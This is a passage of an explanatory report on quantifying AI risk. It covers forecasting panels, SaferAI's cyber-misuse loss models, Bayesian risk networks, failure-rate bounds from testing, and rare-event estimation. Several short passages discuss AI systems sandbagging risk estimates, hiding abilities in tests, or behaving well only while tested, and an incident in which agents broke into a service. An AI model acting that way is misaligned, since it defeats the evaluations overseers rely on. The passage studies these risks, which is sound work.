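| Reached gold-medal level at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The Brier score, a common measure of yes-or-no forecasts, is the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting yes as 1 and no as 0. Lower scores are better. The outcome of the Olympiad question was yes, so a forecast of 2.3 percent would score (1 − 0.023)^2, or 0.95, and one of 8.6 percent would score 0.84. An uninformed forecast of 50 percent would score 0.25.

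Unexpectedly fast progress in language models probably explains all four of these results, so they should not count as four separate failures. By contrast, the forecasters were too optimistic about hydrogen made with renewable electricity, which they expected to become much cheaper than it did. Across all the resolved questions, experts working in their own fields and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public.

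Individual forecasters were no more accurate than a simple rule that assumed nothing would change, or one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably, which supports using panels. But there was only weak evidence that even the median beat the no-change rule, and no evidence that it beat the trend rule.

The institute's newer project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, regularly surveys experts, superforecasters and members of the public about AI. Late in 2025, the median expert predicted that the best AI system would score 14 percent on a set of very hard programming problems in 2026, and 33 percent by the end of 2030. The institute reported in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 percent soon after the survey closed. A reader of that article pointed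 out that the set had only 15 problems. The model had solved five, and a score of 14 percent would have meant solving about two, so the large percentage miss was a difference of about three problems.

A second forecast began to look too low even sooner. Between April and May 2026, the panel predicted how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80 percent reliability by the end of the year, with length measured by the time a human expert would need. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. According to Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert predicted 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5. Before the survey closed, METR reported a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

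These misses are somewhat relevant to forecasts of harm. In the institute's 2026 risk survey, the median expert rated an AI catastrophe by 2050 five times as likely if progress was rapid as if it was slow. Someone who accepts both estimates and learns that progress is faster than expected should raise their overall estimate of the risk. The misses do not show whether either estimate is right, because a system can become able to do longer tasks without becoming more likely to escape control.

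The institute found no significant relationship between forecasters' accuracy on the 38 questions and their beliefs about risk by 2100. Relying on the most accurate forecasters would therefore not clearly support a higher or lower estimate of that risk.

### Who answers, and what they think the question is

A panel's median depends on who joins it. The MIT team directly invited 826 experts, and 163 of them completed the survey. Others volunteered. As Saeri and colleagues acknowledge, people who are worried about AI may be more willing to spend hours on a survey about its dangers. Experts also rated only the risks they said they knew about, and people often study a danger because it already worries them.

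In the 2022 tournament, about 42 percent of the experts and 9 percent of the superforecasters said they had attended a meetup of effective altruists, a movement in which concern about AI is common. Part of the gap between the groups' forecasts may therefore reflect which experts the organisers recruited. Superforecasters were also selected, for their accuracy on short-range questions, where expecting little to change is usually a good strategy.

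*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed AI experts and found that those least familiar with the main ideas of AI safety were also the least concerned about catastrophe. Learning the arguments may make people worry, in which case a panel should give more weight to experts who know them. But people who already worry may also be more likely to learn the arguments. A survey taken at one time can't show which explanation is right, so it isn't clear how to correct for differences in familiarity. Researchers could test this by teaching the arguments to a random half of a group of experts and then comparing how concerned the two halves are.

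Wording can matter even more than selection. The Forecasting Research Institute asked members of the public for the chance of human extinction by 2100. The median answer was 5 percent when people gave a percentage, but 1 in 15 million, or 750,000 times smaller, when they completed "1 in ..." and were shown examples such as the chance of being struck by lightning.

An employee of the institute, commenting in a personal capacity, expected a much smaller effect among tournament participants, because most experts had already formed considered views and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. That is plausible, but a critic replied that an effect this large could be a thousand times smaller and still matter. If wording changed the superforecasters' median of 0.38 percent by even a factor of ten, it could be anywhere from 0.04 to nearly 4 percent, which includes the experts' figure.

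Survey results can also be misreported. In the first wave of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, experts were given descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid progress, and estimated what share of the panel would choose each in 2030 as the closest to what had happened. On average, they expected 23 percent to choose rapid progress, which the institute at first reported as a 23 percent chance of rapid progress. But an expected share is different from a probability. A candidate whom pollsters expect to get 55 percent of the vote may have a 90 percent chance of winning. After critics objected, the institute corrected its report and the announcement, *Introducing LEAP*.

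### Are the numbers too unreliable to use?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argue that governments should not base policy on probabilities of extinction from AI. In a 2024 essay, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they consider three ways to justify such a number and reject each of them:

- **Past cases.** An insurer can predict car crashes because millions of similar drivers have been on the road. AI has no such reference class. An analyst could compare it with earlier technologies, or with species that drove others extinct, and get completely different answers.
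- **Theory.** Scientists can estimate the risk of a giant asteroid strike without having seen one, because they understand orbits and can count asteroids. No accepted theory links the properties of an AI system to the end of humanity.
- **Track record.** People might trust a forecaster's judgement without knowing how it works, if it had often been right about similar events. But nobody has a track record on events this rare.

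A forecaster can be very accurate about next year's test scores and wrong about remote risks by a factor of ten or more without anyone being able to notice. If AI does not cause extinction by 2100, a forecast of 3 percent will get a Brier score of 0.0009 and a forecast of 0.38 percent a score of about 0.00001. Both are nearly perfect, and the difference is too small to matter once scores on ordinary questions are included. To tell which forecaster was better, a judge would need about 100 separate risks, with one forecaster giving each a 3 percent chance and the other 0.38 percent. The chance of at least one disaster would be 95 percent if the first forecaster were right and 32 percent if the second were.

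One reply is that a government that refuses to name a probability still acts as though it had one. Suppose a safety measure costs 1 billion dollars and would halve the chance of a disaster that would cost 1 trillion. On average the measure pays for itself if that chance is above 0.2 percent. A government that rejects it as poor value has in effect judged the chance to be lower, and a stated number would at least let others challenge that judgement. (The costs are invented.)

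The reply shows that governments can't avoid judgement, but it doesn't make anyone's estimate reliable. It also assumes that governments should compare options by their average loss, while some methods for deciding under deep uncertainty don't require a single probability.

Another reply is that an unreliable estimate can be good enough for some decisions. Suppose two groups disagreed about the trillion-dollar disaster as much as the tournament's participants did about extinction, with one saying 3 percent and the other 0.38 percent. Both should still support the billion-dollar measure. If the measure cost 10 billion dollars, it would be worthwhile only if the chance of disaster were above 2 percent, so only the first group should support it. Expert disagreement is therefore a better reason to be cautious about expensive measures than to reject cheap ones. But this reply fails if the true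 chance could be far below the lowest estimate, as the experiment with "1 in 15 million" suggests it might be.

Narayanan and Kapoor's objections apply less to harms that have already begun. Saeri and colleagues note that estimates for cybercrime, for instance, can be based partly on its history, whereas experts disagreed more about AI systems with conflicting goals, which have no such history. A panel's forecast of losses from cybercrime over five years deserves more trust than its forecast of extinction over a century.

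More of the 2022 tournament's questions resolve in 2030, which will add to the track record. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Experts put the chance at 9 percent and superforecasters at 1 percent. If he does, superforecasters will have missed another large advance in AI. Their 0.38 percent estimate for extinction would then look less trustworthy, but the right figure would still be unknown.

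## How is a full quantitative model of an AI risk built?

When MIT FutureTech's experts estimated the chance of a catastrophe from weapons and cyberattacks, each had to consider every attacker, target and method at once. Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, a non-profit that studies how to manage AI risks, ask experts much narrower questions, such as how likely a criminal group using a given AI system is to complete one step of one kind of attack. A computer then combines the answers into an estimate of yearly losses.

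The method, which dates from December 2025, has six steps:

1. Choose the scenarios to model.
2. Split each scenario into quantities that someone can estimate.
3. Estimate the baseline risk, without AI.
4. Choose indicators of what an AI system can do, such as its scores on standard tests.
5. Ask experts how each level of ability would change each quantity.
6. Combine the estimates by Monte Carlo simulation.

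In a companion study, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), the team tried the method on hacking by building nine models of cyberattacks, ranging from email fraud by amateurs to espionage by states.

### The arithmetic of uplift

For deliberate misuse, the method multiplies four quantities:

expected yearly loss = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

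Suppose 100 criminals each attempt a certain attack twice a year. The attack has four steps, each with a 0.5 chance of success once the earlier ones have succeeded, and a completed attack costs the victim $1 million. The chance of completing all four steps is 0.5^4, or 0.0625, so the 200 attempts lead to 12.5 successes and $12.5 million of losses a year. Now suppose AI tools attract another 50 criminals and raise the chance of each step to 0.6. (All these figures are invented.)

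| Case | Attempts per year | Chance of success | Expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI (baseline) | 200 | 6.25% | $12.5 million |
| More attackers only | 300 | 6.25% | $18.8 million |
| Better success only | 200 | 12.96% | $25.9 million |
| Both | 300 | 12.96% | $38.9 million |

The uplift is $26.4 million. More attackers alone would add $6.3 million and greater success alone would add $13.4 million, for a total of $19.7 million. The other $6.7 million arises because the extra attackers are also more successful, and analysts could reasonably assign it to either cause. Expressing each effect as a multiplier avoids this problem, because the two multiply to give the full increase. More attackers raise the loss by a factor of 1.5 and greater success raises it by a factor of 2.07, for a combined factor of 3.11.

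This split affects which safeguard to choose. Keeping out the 50 new criminals would save about $13 million a year. If attackers couldn't find a way around it, a barrier that cut the chance of success at one step from 0.6 to 0.1 would reduce the loss to $6.5 million, about half the loss before AI.

### Choosing scenarios and steps

Analysts start by combining kinds of attacker, target and method. SaferAI's categories for hacking allow 560 combinations, so the team kept only those that were realistic, had happened often, and seemed likely to get worse with AI. It also modelled similar attackers against small and large organisations, to see whether AI would help the attackers go after better-defended targets.

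This selection favours familiar attacks, and all nine scenarios start with human attackers. Murray and colleagues acknowledged that AI agents might become attackers themselves, but thought such novel scenarios would probably make up a fairly small part of the risk over the next 12 months. Seven months later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, though one incident can't show that the team was wrong about the share of losses.

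The team split scenarios into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts hackers' activities into 14 tactics. It kept a tactic only if failing at it would ruin the attack. Small steps are easier to estimate than large ones, and they show more precisely where a safeguard would help. But an expert who judges a whole stage can allow for many ways of completing it, some of which will be missing from a list of small steps. Two experts may also imagine different methods for the same step, so their combined estimates may describe an attack that nobody had in mind.

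The number of steps in a model can change its result. In the worked case, AI made each of four steps a fifth more likely to succeed, which raised the attack's overall chance of success by a factor of 2.07. If analysts had split the same attack into eight steps and experts had again raised each chance by a fifth, the factor would have been 4.3. Experts should give smaller increases for smaller steps, but they may not.

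How much detail a model should include was one of the main disputes at a workshop of 22 experts, described by Jackson and colleagues in September 2026. Participants doubted that current data could justify complicated models, and worried that detail would make weak estimates look accurate. Adding detail is difficult partly because the quantities in a model may be linked, and most models ignore these links. Five quantities form 10 possible pairs, and ten form 45.

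### Estimating the baseline

The baseline figures for hacking came from police, government agencies, security companies and news reports. Most of the data covered the previous two or three years, when AI was much less useful to hackers. In May 2024, for example, OpenAI's GPT-4o solved only 12.5 percent of the tasks in Cybench, a hacking test.

A specialist reviewed each baseline model. To test whether these reviews catch mistakes, the team gave one reviewer twelve probabilities after falsifying three of them and the reasons given for those three. He objected to all three, which is encouraging, but the test was small.

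New baselines will be harder to establish as hackers use AI for more of their work, because there will be fewer records of attacks made without it. The workshop's participants thought researchers might eventually have to recruit people and compare what they can do with and without AI.

### Turning test scores into estimates

The team considered about two dozen hacking tests and chose two. Cybench has 40 puzzles from hacking contests, and BountyBench has 40 real software flaws that companies had offered rewards for finding. The best AI systems were still far from perfect on both tests, and fixed scoring makes results from different years comparable. Neither test measures how well an AI system deceives people, although some of the nine scenarios depend on deception.

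The researchers ranked each test's tasks by difficulty and selected five. For each one, they asked experts to suppose it was the hardest task an AI system could reliably solve, and to estimate each quantity for attackers with full access to that system. The five answers form a curve. When a new system appears, analysts can look up its test score on the curve without consulting the experts again. This works only until a system can solve the hardest task, because the curve stops there.

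To collect the estimates, the team used a protocol called IDEA, which stands for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate". It is a modified Delphi process in which the experts do meet:

- **Investigate.** Each expert studies the evidence and makes private estimates, with reasons.
- **Discuss.** The experts compare their reasoning in a meeting. In the cyber study, superforecasters led it.
- **Estimate.** Each expert privately gives a second set of estimates.
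- **Aggregate.** The organisers combine the second set.

For every quantity, an expert gives the lowest and highest plausible values, a best guess, and a percentage for how confident they are that the true value lies in that range. People tend to make their ranges too narrow when asked for a set confidence level, such as 90 percent, and letting them choose the percentage is meant to reduce that overconfidence.

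All this takes a lot of work. One scenario had ten quantities to estimate at each of five levels of AI ability, so each expert had to make 50 estimates per round. The researchers approached 43 specialists, and nine agreed to take part.

### Combining the estimates

The lowest value, best guess and highest value make up a three-point estimate. A computer turns each one into a distribution, which is a curve showing how plausible every possible value is. For probabilities, SaferAI uses beta distributions, which stay between 0 and 1 and can lean towards either end. For quantities with no natural upper limit, such as damage, it uses a related curve called a PERT distribution. If a is the lowest possible value, b the highest and m the most likely, then:

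mean = (a + 4m + b) / 6

Suppose an expert's best guess for the damage from one attack is $1 million, with limits of $0.5 million and $5 million. The mean is $1.58 million, because the damage could exceed the best guess by far more than it could fall short. Using this mean in the worked case raises the expected loss with AI from $38.9 million to $61.6 million. (In practice, if the expert is only 80 percent sure of the range, the computer extends the curve beyond it.)

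The simulation then picks one expert at random, draws a value for each quantity from that expert's curves, and calculates the yearly loss. After many repetitions, analysts can make statements such as "there is a 10 percent chance that expected losses exceed $100 million a year".

Using only one expert's estimates in each run preserves the connection between that person's views on different steps. Suppose one expert gives each of four steps a 40 percent chance of success and another gives each step 80 percent. The chances that all four steps succeed are then 2.6 and 41 percent, which average 21.8 percent. Choosing an expert at random for each step would give an average of only 13 percent, because pessimism about one step would be unrelated to pessimism about the next.

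For extreme outcomes, the most serious weakness is that the ranges describe uncertainty about the average damage, not how much damage varies between attacks. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that this probably underestimates heavy-tailed risks and recommend modelling those separately.

The worked case has about 39 successful attacks a year with AI. If 1 success in 10,000 caused $20 billion of damage instead of $1 million, such an attack would happen about once in 257 years, but including it would triple the expected loss. An expert who had a typical attack in mind could easily leave out this rare one.

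### What the cyber study found

In seven of the nine scenarios, the estimated loss was higher with the best AI systems of October 2025 than without AI. It rose significantly again for a hypothetical system that could solve every task in both tests. AI increased the number of attackers, the number of attempts, the chance of success and the damage, but none of these was the main cause of the higher loss in every scenario. AI also did not consistently help either amateurs or professionals more.

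The nine human experts worked on only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses, in which criminals lock a company's files and demand payment. They disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. Their disagreement about quantities grew as the imagined AI system became more capable. This may be partly because estimates of quantities have no upper limit, unlike probabilities, which can't exceed 1.

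The experts' ranges only partly reflected how sure they should have been. An expert whose estimates are far from the others' has reason to be less certain and give wider ranges. The researchers scored how closely each expert followed this pattern, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. Scores ran from 0.08 to 0.8 and averaged 0.38. One expert's estimate for attackers with AI was a third of the baseline, apparently because the expert had not taken the baseline into account. Another gave the same estimate for every level of AI ability.

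Murray and colleagues advise against using the study's exact numbers to make decisions yet. They published the numbers so that other specialists could find which estimates they disagreed with. That is a good use of the numbers, especially since people supplied the uplift estimates for only one of the nine scenarios.

### AI systems as simulated experts

For the rest, the team instructed Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 to play five security specialists. In each role, the model analysed a test task, assessed how much an AI system that could solve it would help an attacker, checked its first answer for overconfidence, and gave an estimate with reasons. A human specialist then reviewed the results for implausible values.

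The researchers could compare the model's estimates with those of human experts for the ransomware scenario. The model's probabilities were within 6 percent of the experts' on average, and never more than 15 percent away. Its estimates of quantities were up to 70 percent lower. The experts' estimates of the increase in total risk were sometimes more than ten times the model's.

Moderate differences between estimates can produce a gap that large because the method multiplies the estimates together. If the model's figures for attackers, attempts and damage were each half the human figures, and its probability for each of four steps were 6 percent lower, its total would be about a tenth of the human total.

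For some quantities, the model also illogically gave a lower uplift for a more capable AI system than for a less capable one, although its instructions said that the more capable system could do everything the other could. The five simulated specialists agreed with one another more than the people did. Their agreement may have been correct, but it is weaker evidence than the same agreement among five people because they all relied on the same training.

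This does not show that the human estimates were better. In earlier experiments, the simulated experts' answers followed trends similar to those of one group of human specialists but not another. If the people overestimated how much AI helps criminals, the model's lower figures could be more accurate.

Some workshop participants were uneasy about simulated experts, but there was also strong interest in testing whether they work, because few people know both hacking and AI well. Participants also discussed using superforecasters, but did not settle whether generalists could judge such technical questions. Jackson and colleagues think analysts rely on expert estimates partly because existing tests are so unlike real attacks. More realistic tests would reduce the need for these estimates.

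Using AI to estimate the danger of AI is also circular. If today's models tend to underrate how useful they are to criminals, their estimates of the risk will be too low. A more capable system might recognise the purpose of the questions and deliberately give low answers. If it also hid its abilities during testing, the test scores and the estimates would both be too low, and comparing them would not expose the error. Murray and colleagues expect that in a more complete risk model, the chance that tests understate what AI can do would matter more than any other quantity.

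### A network that estimates whether a threshold has been crossed

In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) propose a model that estimates the chance that AI has pushed a risk past the level society will tolerate, rather than the yearly loss. They would use a Bayesian network, in which nodes represent variables and arrows represent the influences between them.

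Their example is phishing, in which criminals send messages that trick people into giving away passwords or money. One node could represent how convincing AI-written messages are, and another how well companies detect them. The final node is the level of risk, with states such as low, medium, high and intolerable.

Analysts can base the probabilities on several kinds of evidence. In one experiment, 54 percent of people clicked on a link in personalised phishing messages from an automated system. The rate was about the same for messages by human experts, and 12 percent for ordinary phishing. Other evidence is harder to use. Recorded phishing attacks quadrupled between the second quarters of 2020 and 2025, but this does not show how much of the rise AI caused. Jackson and colleagues also warn that reports from the security industry may exaggerate threats to increase sales.

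When new evidence arrives, the probabilities change throughout the network. Suppose there is a 30 percent chance that an AI system writes messages as well as an expert criminal. If it does, the chance that the risk is intolerable is 40 percent, and if it doesn't, 5 percent. The overall chance is:

(0.3 × 0.4) + (0.7 × 0.05) = 0.155

The developer then runs a test that 90 percent of expert-level systems and 20 percent of weaker ones pass. If the system passes, the chance that it is expert-level rises to 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.14), or 66 percent, and the chance of intolerable risk rises from 15.5 to 28 percent. A developer that had promised to delay release if the chance of intolerable risk exceeded 25 percent would now have to wait. The figures and the promise are invented. Analysts can also reason backwards from the risk to the system's capability. If they learned that the risk was intolerable,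 the chance that the system was expert-level would be 0.12 / 0.155, or 77 percent, even without the test.

No calculation can decide where "intolerable" begins. Jackson and colleagues regard that as a question for society.

SaferAI's models are also Bayesian networks, but much simpler ones. In these models, an attack fails if any step fails, so experts only need to estimate how likely each step is to succeed if the earlier ones did. This keeps the number of estimates manageable, but it means the network can't be used to calculate many other probabilities, such as how likely one step was to succeed given that another had failed.

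A fuller network soon requires too many probabilities. If a node has four states and two causes with four states each, the causes can combine in 16 ways. Each combination requires three estimates, since the four probabilities must sum to 1, which makes 48 in total. With five such causes, the total is 3,072. No panel could make that many careful judgements for one node, and there would be no data for most of the combinations.

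A standard Bayesian network cannot contain a feedback loop, meaning a path of arrows that leads back to the node where it started. But successful phishing leads companies to improve their filters, which leads criminals to change their messages, which affects how much phishing succeeds. An analyst can represent this by copying every node for each month and drawing arrows from one month to the next. Modelling a year then requires twelve copies of each node, as well as estimates of how quickly companies and criminals respond.

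The workshop's participants thought most current risk models handle changing defences poorly. Defenders can respond during an attack, and both sides change their habits from month to month. Analysts could simulate individual attackers and defenders reacting to each other, but that would require many more assumptions. They could also keep the models simple and replace them often. Participants feared that the field had too few resources to keep up.

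### Why the method may not extend to loss of control

Murray and colleagues believe their approach could also cover loss of control over AI, because that too involves an actor, a sequence of steps and a measurable harm. So far they have tested it in depth only on hacking, and much of what they relied on for those tests has no clear equivalent for loss of control.

| What the model needs | Cyber losses | Loss of control |
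|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Years of crime records | No ordinary baseline, because the event requires AI |
| Attackers and attempts | Criminal groups and their attacks | Unclear whether to count systems, copies or tasks |
| Standard list of steps | MITRE ATT&CK | No shared equivalent |
| Indicators | Tests of hacking ability | Evidence of what a system would try to do, as well as what it could do |
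| Size of harm | Dollars | A permanent loss with no agreed price |

How analysts count attempts could decide the result. Suppose each attempt had a one in a million chance of ending in permanent loss of control, independently of the others. The yearly chance would be 0.1 percent with 1,000 attempts a year and 63 percent with a million. If an AI system runs as thousands of copies that each do hundreds of tasks a day, analysts could defend very different counts. The formula for expected losses also assumes that attacks can succeed repeatedly, but people can permanently lose control only once.

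Gradual loss of control fits SaferAI's method even less well. SaferAI does not claim that the method works for diffuse risks that build up through cascading effects over time, and the pathway in *Gradual Disempowerment* closely matches that description.

Developers can still measure some steps. For example, they can run thousands of trials in which an AI agent breaks a rule, and count how often a monitoring system catches it. This would give a reasonable estimate of how reliably one barrier works, as long as the agent behaved in the trials as it would in real use. The trials would not measure how often agents would try to escape control, or what would happen after one succeeded.

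Touzet and colleagues looked at five other dangerous industries (nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarines) and found that regulators in all five combine probability estimates with firm guarantees against certain unacceptable events. The researchers want the same for advanced AI, but developers understand too little about how their systems work internally to give strong guarantees. Touzet and colleagues therefore call for research into AI systems whose safety developers could prove, starting with protection against the most severe risks.

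## How can a model be checked when the event has never happened?

An insurer can check a model of flood damage against the floods of the next ten years, but nobody can do that for a model of permanent loss of control over AI. As Jackson and colleagues observe, nobody can show that such a model is accurate until there are outcomes to compare it with, and the model is meant to help people avoid those outcomes. Analysts can still check parts of it, starting with how often an AI system fails in tests.

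### What a clean test record shows

Suppose an AI agent completes n test tasks without doing anything dangerous. If the chance of a dangerous action is p on every task, and the tasks are independent, the chance of a clean record is (1 − p)^n. To find the largest p that is still plausible, analysts usually ask when a clean record would become a 1-in-20 surprise:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

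The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −2.996. The result is a 95 percent upper bound.

| Tests with no failure | Highest plausible failure rate | Failures at that rate in a billion uses |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 10 million |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 million |
| 3 million | 1 in a million | 1,000 |
| 3 billion | 1 in a billion | 1 |

Ruling out a failure rate of one in a million takes about three million tests, and even that may not be enough. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) points out that if more than a billion people ran agents continuously, a one-in-a-billion failure could happen many times.

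The bound is an upper limit, so the true rate could be zero, but it holds only if the tests resemble real use. A developer who makes three million tests by rewording 1,000 prompts may learn little more than from the original 1,000. Touzet and colleagues warn that an AI system's behaviour in the laboratory is unlikely to show how it will behave elsewhere, or how it will interact with users and other AI systems.

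The rule also fails if the developer repeats a test until the system passes. A system that fails once in 1,000 tasks has a 5 percent chance of completing 3,000 tasks without a failure. If the developer runs the whole set ten times and reports only the best result, the chance of reporting no failures rises to 1 − 0.95^10, or 40 percent.

*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) examines more elaborate statistical guarantees for agents that carry out multi-step tasks. It warns that people may treat the guarantees as unconditional claims of safety, although they depend on assumptions that the audits don't test.

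### Kinds of failure that nobody has seen

Developers can often fix a failure once they have seen it, so the worst surprises after release may come from kinds of failure that never appeared in testing. The standard way to estimate how common these are comes from a 1953 method for a similar problem, the chance that the next animal a naturalist sees will belong to a new species. The estimate is the number of species seen exactly once, divided by the number of animals seen. If 1,000 test sessions produced 40 kinds of failure that each appeared only once, the chance that the next session would reveal a new kind is about 4 percent. (These figures are invented.)

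*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) adapts this idea for developers who check their results as they go and stop when the numbers look good enough. An ordinary 95 percent bound can then be wrong more than 5 percent of the time, because each check, like a repeated test, is another chance to get a good result by luck. The paper's bound stays valid however often the developer checks. The method keeps a running score, like the winnings of a gambler who bets that new kinds of failure have become rare. The score rises after each session without a new kind of failure and falls whenever one appears. A high score would be very unlikely if new kinds were still common, so it is evidence that they have become rare.

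They tried it on records of about 5,000 real sessions with AI coding agents, in which the failures fell into 538 categories. It took 3,045 sessions on average to show that the next session had less than a 10 percent chance of revealing a new kind of failure. That is a lot of testing for a weak assurance, since at that limit a developer should still expect a new kind of failure in about one of the next ten sessions. The method also counts every new kind of failure equally, whether the agent writes a clumsy function or deletes a hospital's records.

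Checking thousands of sessions by hand takes a lot of work. Using an AI judge for most of the checking, with spot checks against the correct answers, reduced the number of correct labels needed from 3,045 to 896. But it raised the number of sessions to 8,943, because the calculation had to allow for the judge's mistakes.

### Estimating failures too rare to observe

Researchers have also tried to estimate failure rates far below 3/n. In one technique, importance sampling, they test the inputs most likely to cause failures more often than those inputs would normally occur, then correct the estimate to account for this. Suppose a dangerous response occurs on one input in a million, so that 10,000 ordinary tests would probably find none. If a tester makes the inputs that trigger it 1,000 times more common, 10,000 tests will produce about 10 failures. Counting each as one thousandth of a failure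 gives 0.01 failures in 10,000 tests, or one in a million.

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) compared methods of this kind on very small language models. The task was to estimate how often a random input would make a model choose one particular word or word fragment next. Wu and Hilton measured the true probabilities, which lay between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion, with about 4.3 billion runs for each type of input. They then tested how well each method could estimate them with the computing equivalent of about 65,000 runs. Importance sampling did best, followed by a method that fits a curve to the model's internal activity and extends it to rare cases. Both did better than plain sampling.

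Importance sampling has to find at least one input that triggers the failure, and some triggers may be practically impossible to find. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a function that scrambles its input. Treating the scrambling as random gives an estimate of a chosen output's probability, even though nobody can work backwards to an input that produces it. Wu and Hilton remain interested in methods based on a model's internal activity because these don't require finding such an input.

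When a search fails to find a rare event, the estimated probability is often exactly zero, which is a dangerous mistake in a safety test. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) tried to avoid this by dividing one very rare event into a series of less rare ones, much as an event tree does. For example, if five stages each have a 1 in 10 chance given the ones before, the whole event has a 1 in 100,000 chance. Their method often beat the best alternative when they penalised overestimates and underestimates about equally. When they penalised underestimates much more heavily, a method that tended to overestimate could do better. The heavier penalty would suit an audit for catastrophic failures, where a false alarm takes some engineering time but a missed failure could do far more harm.

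Both studies used small models and single words, whereas a dangerous plan might take an agent hours to carry out. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) moves closer to real use. It samples answers from a deliberately unsafe version of a model, then corrects for how that version differs from the original to estimate how often the original would give a harmful answer to a particular question.

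*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) examines how the risk of a harmful answer changes as a model is asked more questions. A model that refuses a dangerous request may comply if someone asks often enough, so every question has some probability of producing a harmful answer. The researchers measured this probability for a small set of questions and used the ten highest values to forecast the highest value in a much larger set. They relied on extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the size of a 100-year flood from a few decades of records.

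In their method, the logarithm of the worst question's probability shrinks by a constant proportion each time the number of questions grows tenfold. Suppose the worst of 100 questions has a probability of 10^−6, and the worst of 1,000 has 10^−4. The exponent has shrunk by a third, so the method extends the pattern:

| Questions | Exponent of 10 | Chance of a harmful answer to the worst question |
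|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | −6 | 1 in a million |
| 1,000 (measured) | −4 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | −2.67 | 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | −1.78 | 1 in 60 |
| 1,000,000 (forecast) | −1.19 | 1 in 15 |

These measured values are invented. If the second had been 1 in 30,000, the forecast for a million questions would have been about 1 in 70, so a modest error in the small sample would also make the forecast wrong.

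When Jones and colleagues used 900 questions to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86 percent of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the truth, compared with 72 percent across all their misuse tests. Their method, which fits a curve to only the riskiest questions, underestimated the danger 34 percent of the time. A simpler method that fitted a curve to all the questions underestimated it 72 percent of the time. They also found that the total risk can be high even when no single question is dangerous, because many small chances add up.

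These are good results for a difficult problem, but the forecasts reached only about 1,000 times the size of the test. The researchers also assumed that the questions people ask after release will be like those in the test. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) notes that such forecasts can fail if real use includes a rare kind of input that the test lacked. Attackers look for those inputs. A deceptive AI system would make the problem worse if it behaved well until it saw a sign that it was no longer in a test.

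### When the argument is wrong

For most catastrophes there is nothing to sample, and a claim that the risk is tiny depends on a theoretical argument. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a report which puts the risk at one in a billion really gives the risk on the assumption that its argument is sound. The full probability also includes the chance that it isn't:

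P(catastrophe) = P(catastrophe if sound) × P(sound) + P(catastrophe if flawed) × P(flawed)

Suppose the report puts the risk of catastrophe at about one in a billion, but its argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the catastrophe has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening if the argument is flawed. The possible flaw adds one in a million to the risk, so the total is about 1,000 times the report's figure. Finding out whether the argument is sound could change that total a great deal, while improving the report's calculation would barely change it.

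The chance of a serious flaw may be higher than 1 in 1,000. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted.

"Probing the Improbable" distinguishes between errors in a theory, errors in the model built on it, and errors in the calculation. In 1954, American scientists expected a hydrogen bomb test called Castle Bravo to have the force of 4 to 8 million tons of TNT. It had the force of 15 million tons, and its fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. The designers understood the physics, but their model left out a reaction in one form of lithium that supplied most of the energy.

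The more steps an argument has, the more likely it is to contain an error. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, an American particle accelerator, started running, physicists estimated the chance that it would create a kind of matter able to consume the Earth. They used an argument of about 30 steps to conclude that the chance was less than 2 in a billion per year. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3 percent.

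The accelerator had been running for five years when two other researchers found a mistake in its safety case. The safety case had treated the Earth's survival as evidence that such collisions are harmless, but observers can only find themselves on a planet that has survived. The corrected estimate of the risk was even lower, below one in a trillion per year, so the mistake had not hidden a danger. Experts had nevertheless accepted the safety case with the mistake in it.

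A very small probability estimate can hide the chance that the estimate itself is wrong. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), a physicist discussing the risk of a disastrous black hole at a newer accelerator in Europe spoke of probabilities below 10^−40. Even a one-in-a-billion chance that someone had made a mistake would be vastly larger than that.

A second argument helps if it doesn't depend on the first. If two independent arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing, the chance that both fail is 1 in a million. If the catastrophe still has a 1 in 1,000 chance when both fail, that possibility adds one in a billion to the risk. The physicists who assessed the European accelerator used two such arguments: they gave reasons why any black holes should evaporate, and separately used the survival of dense stars to show that stable ones would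 not destroy the Earth quickly.

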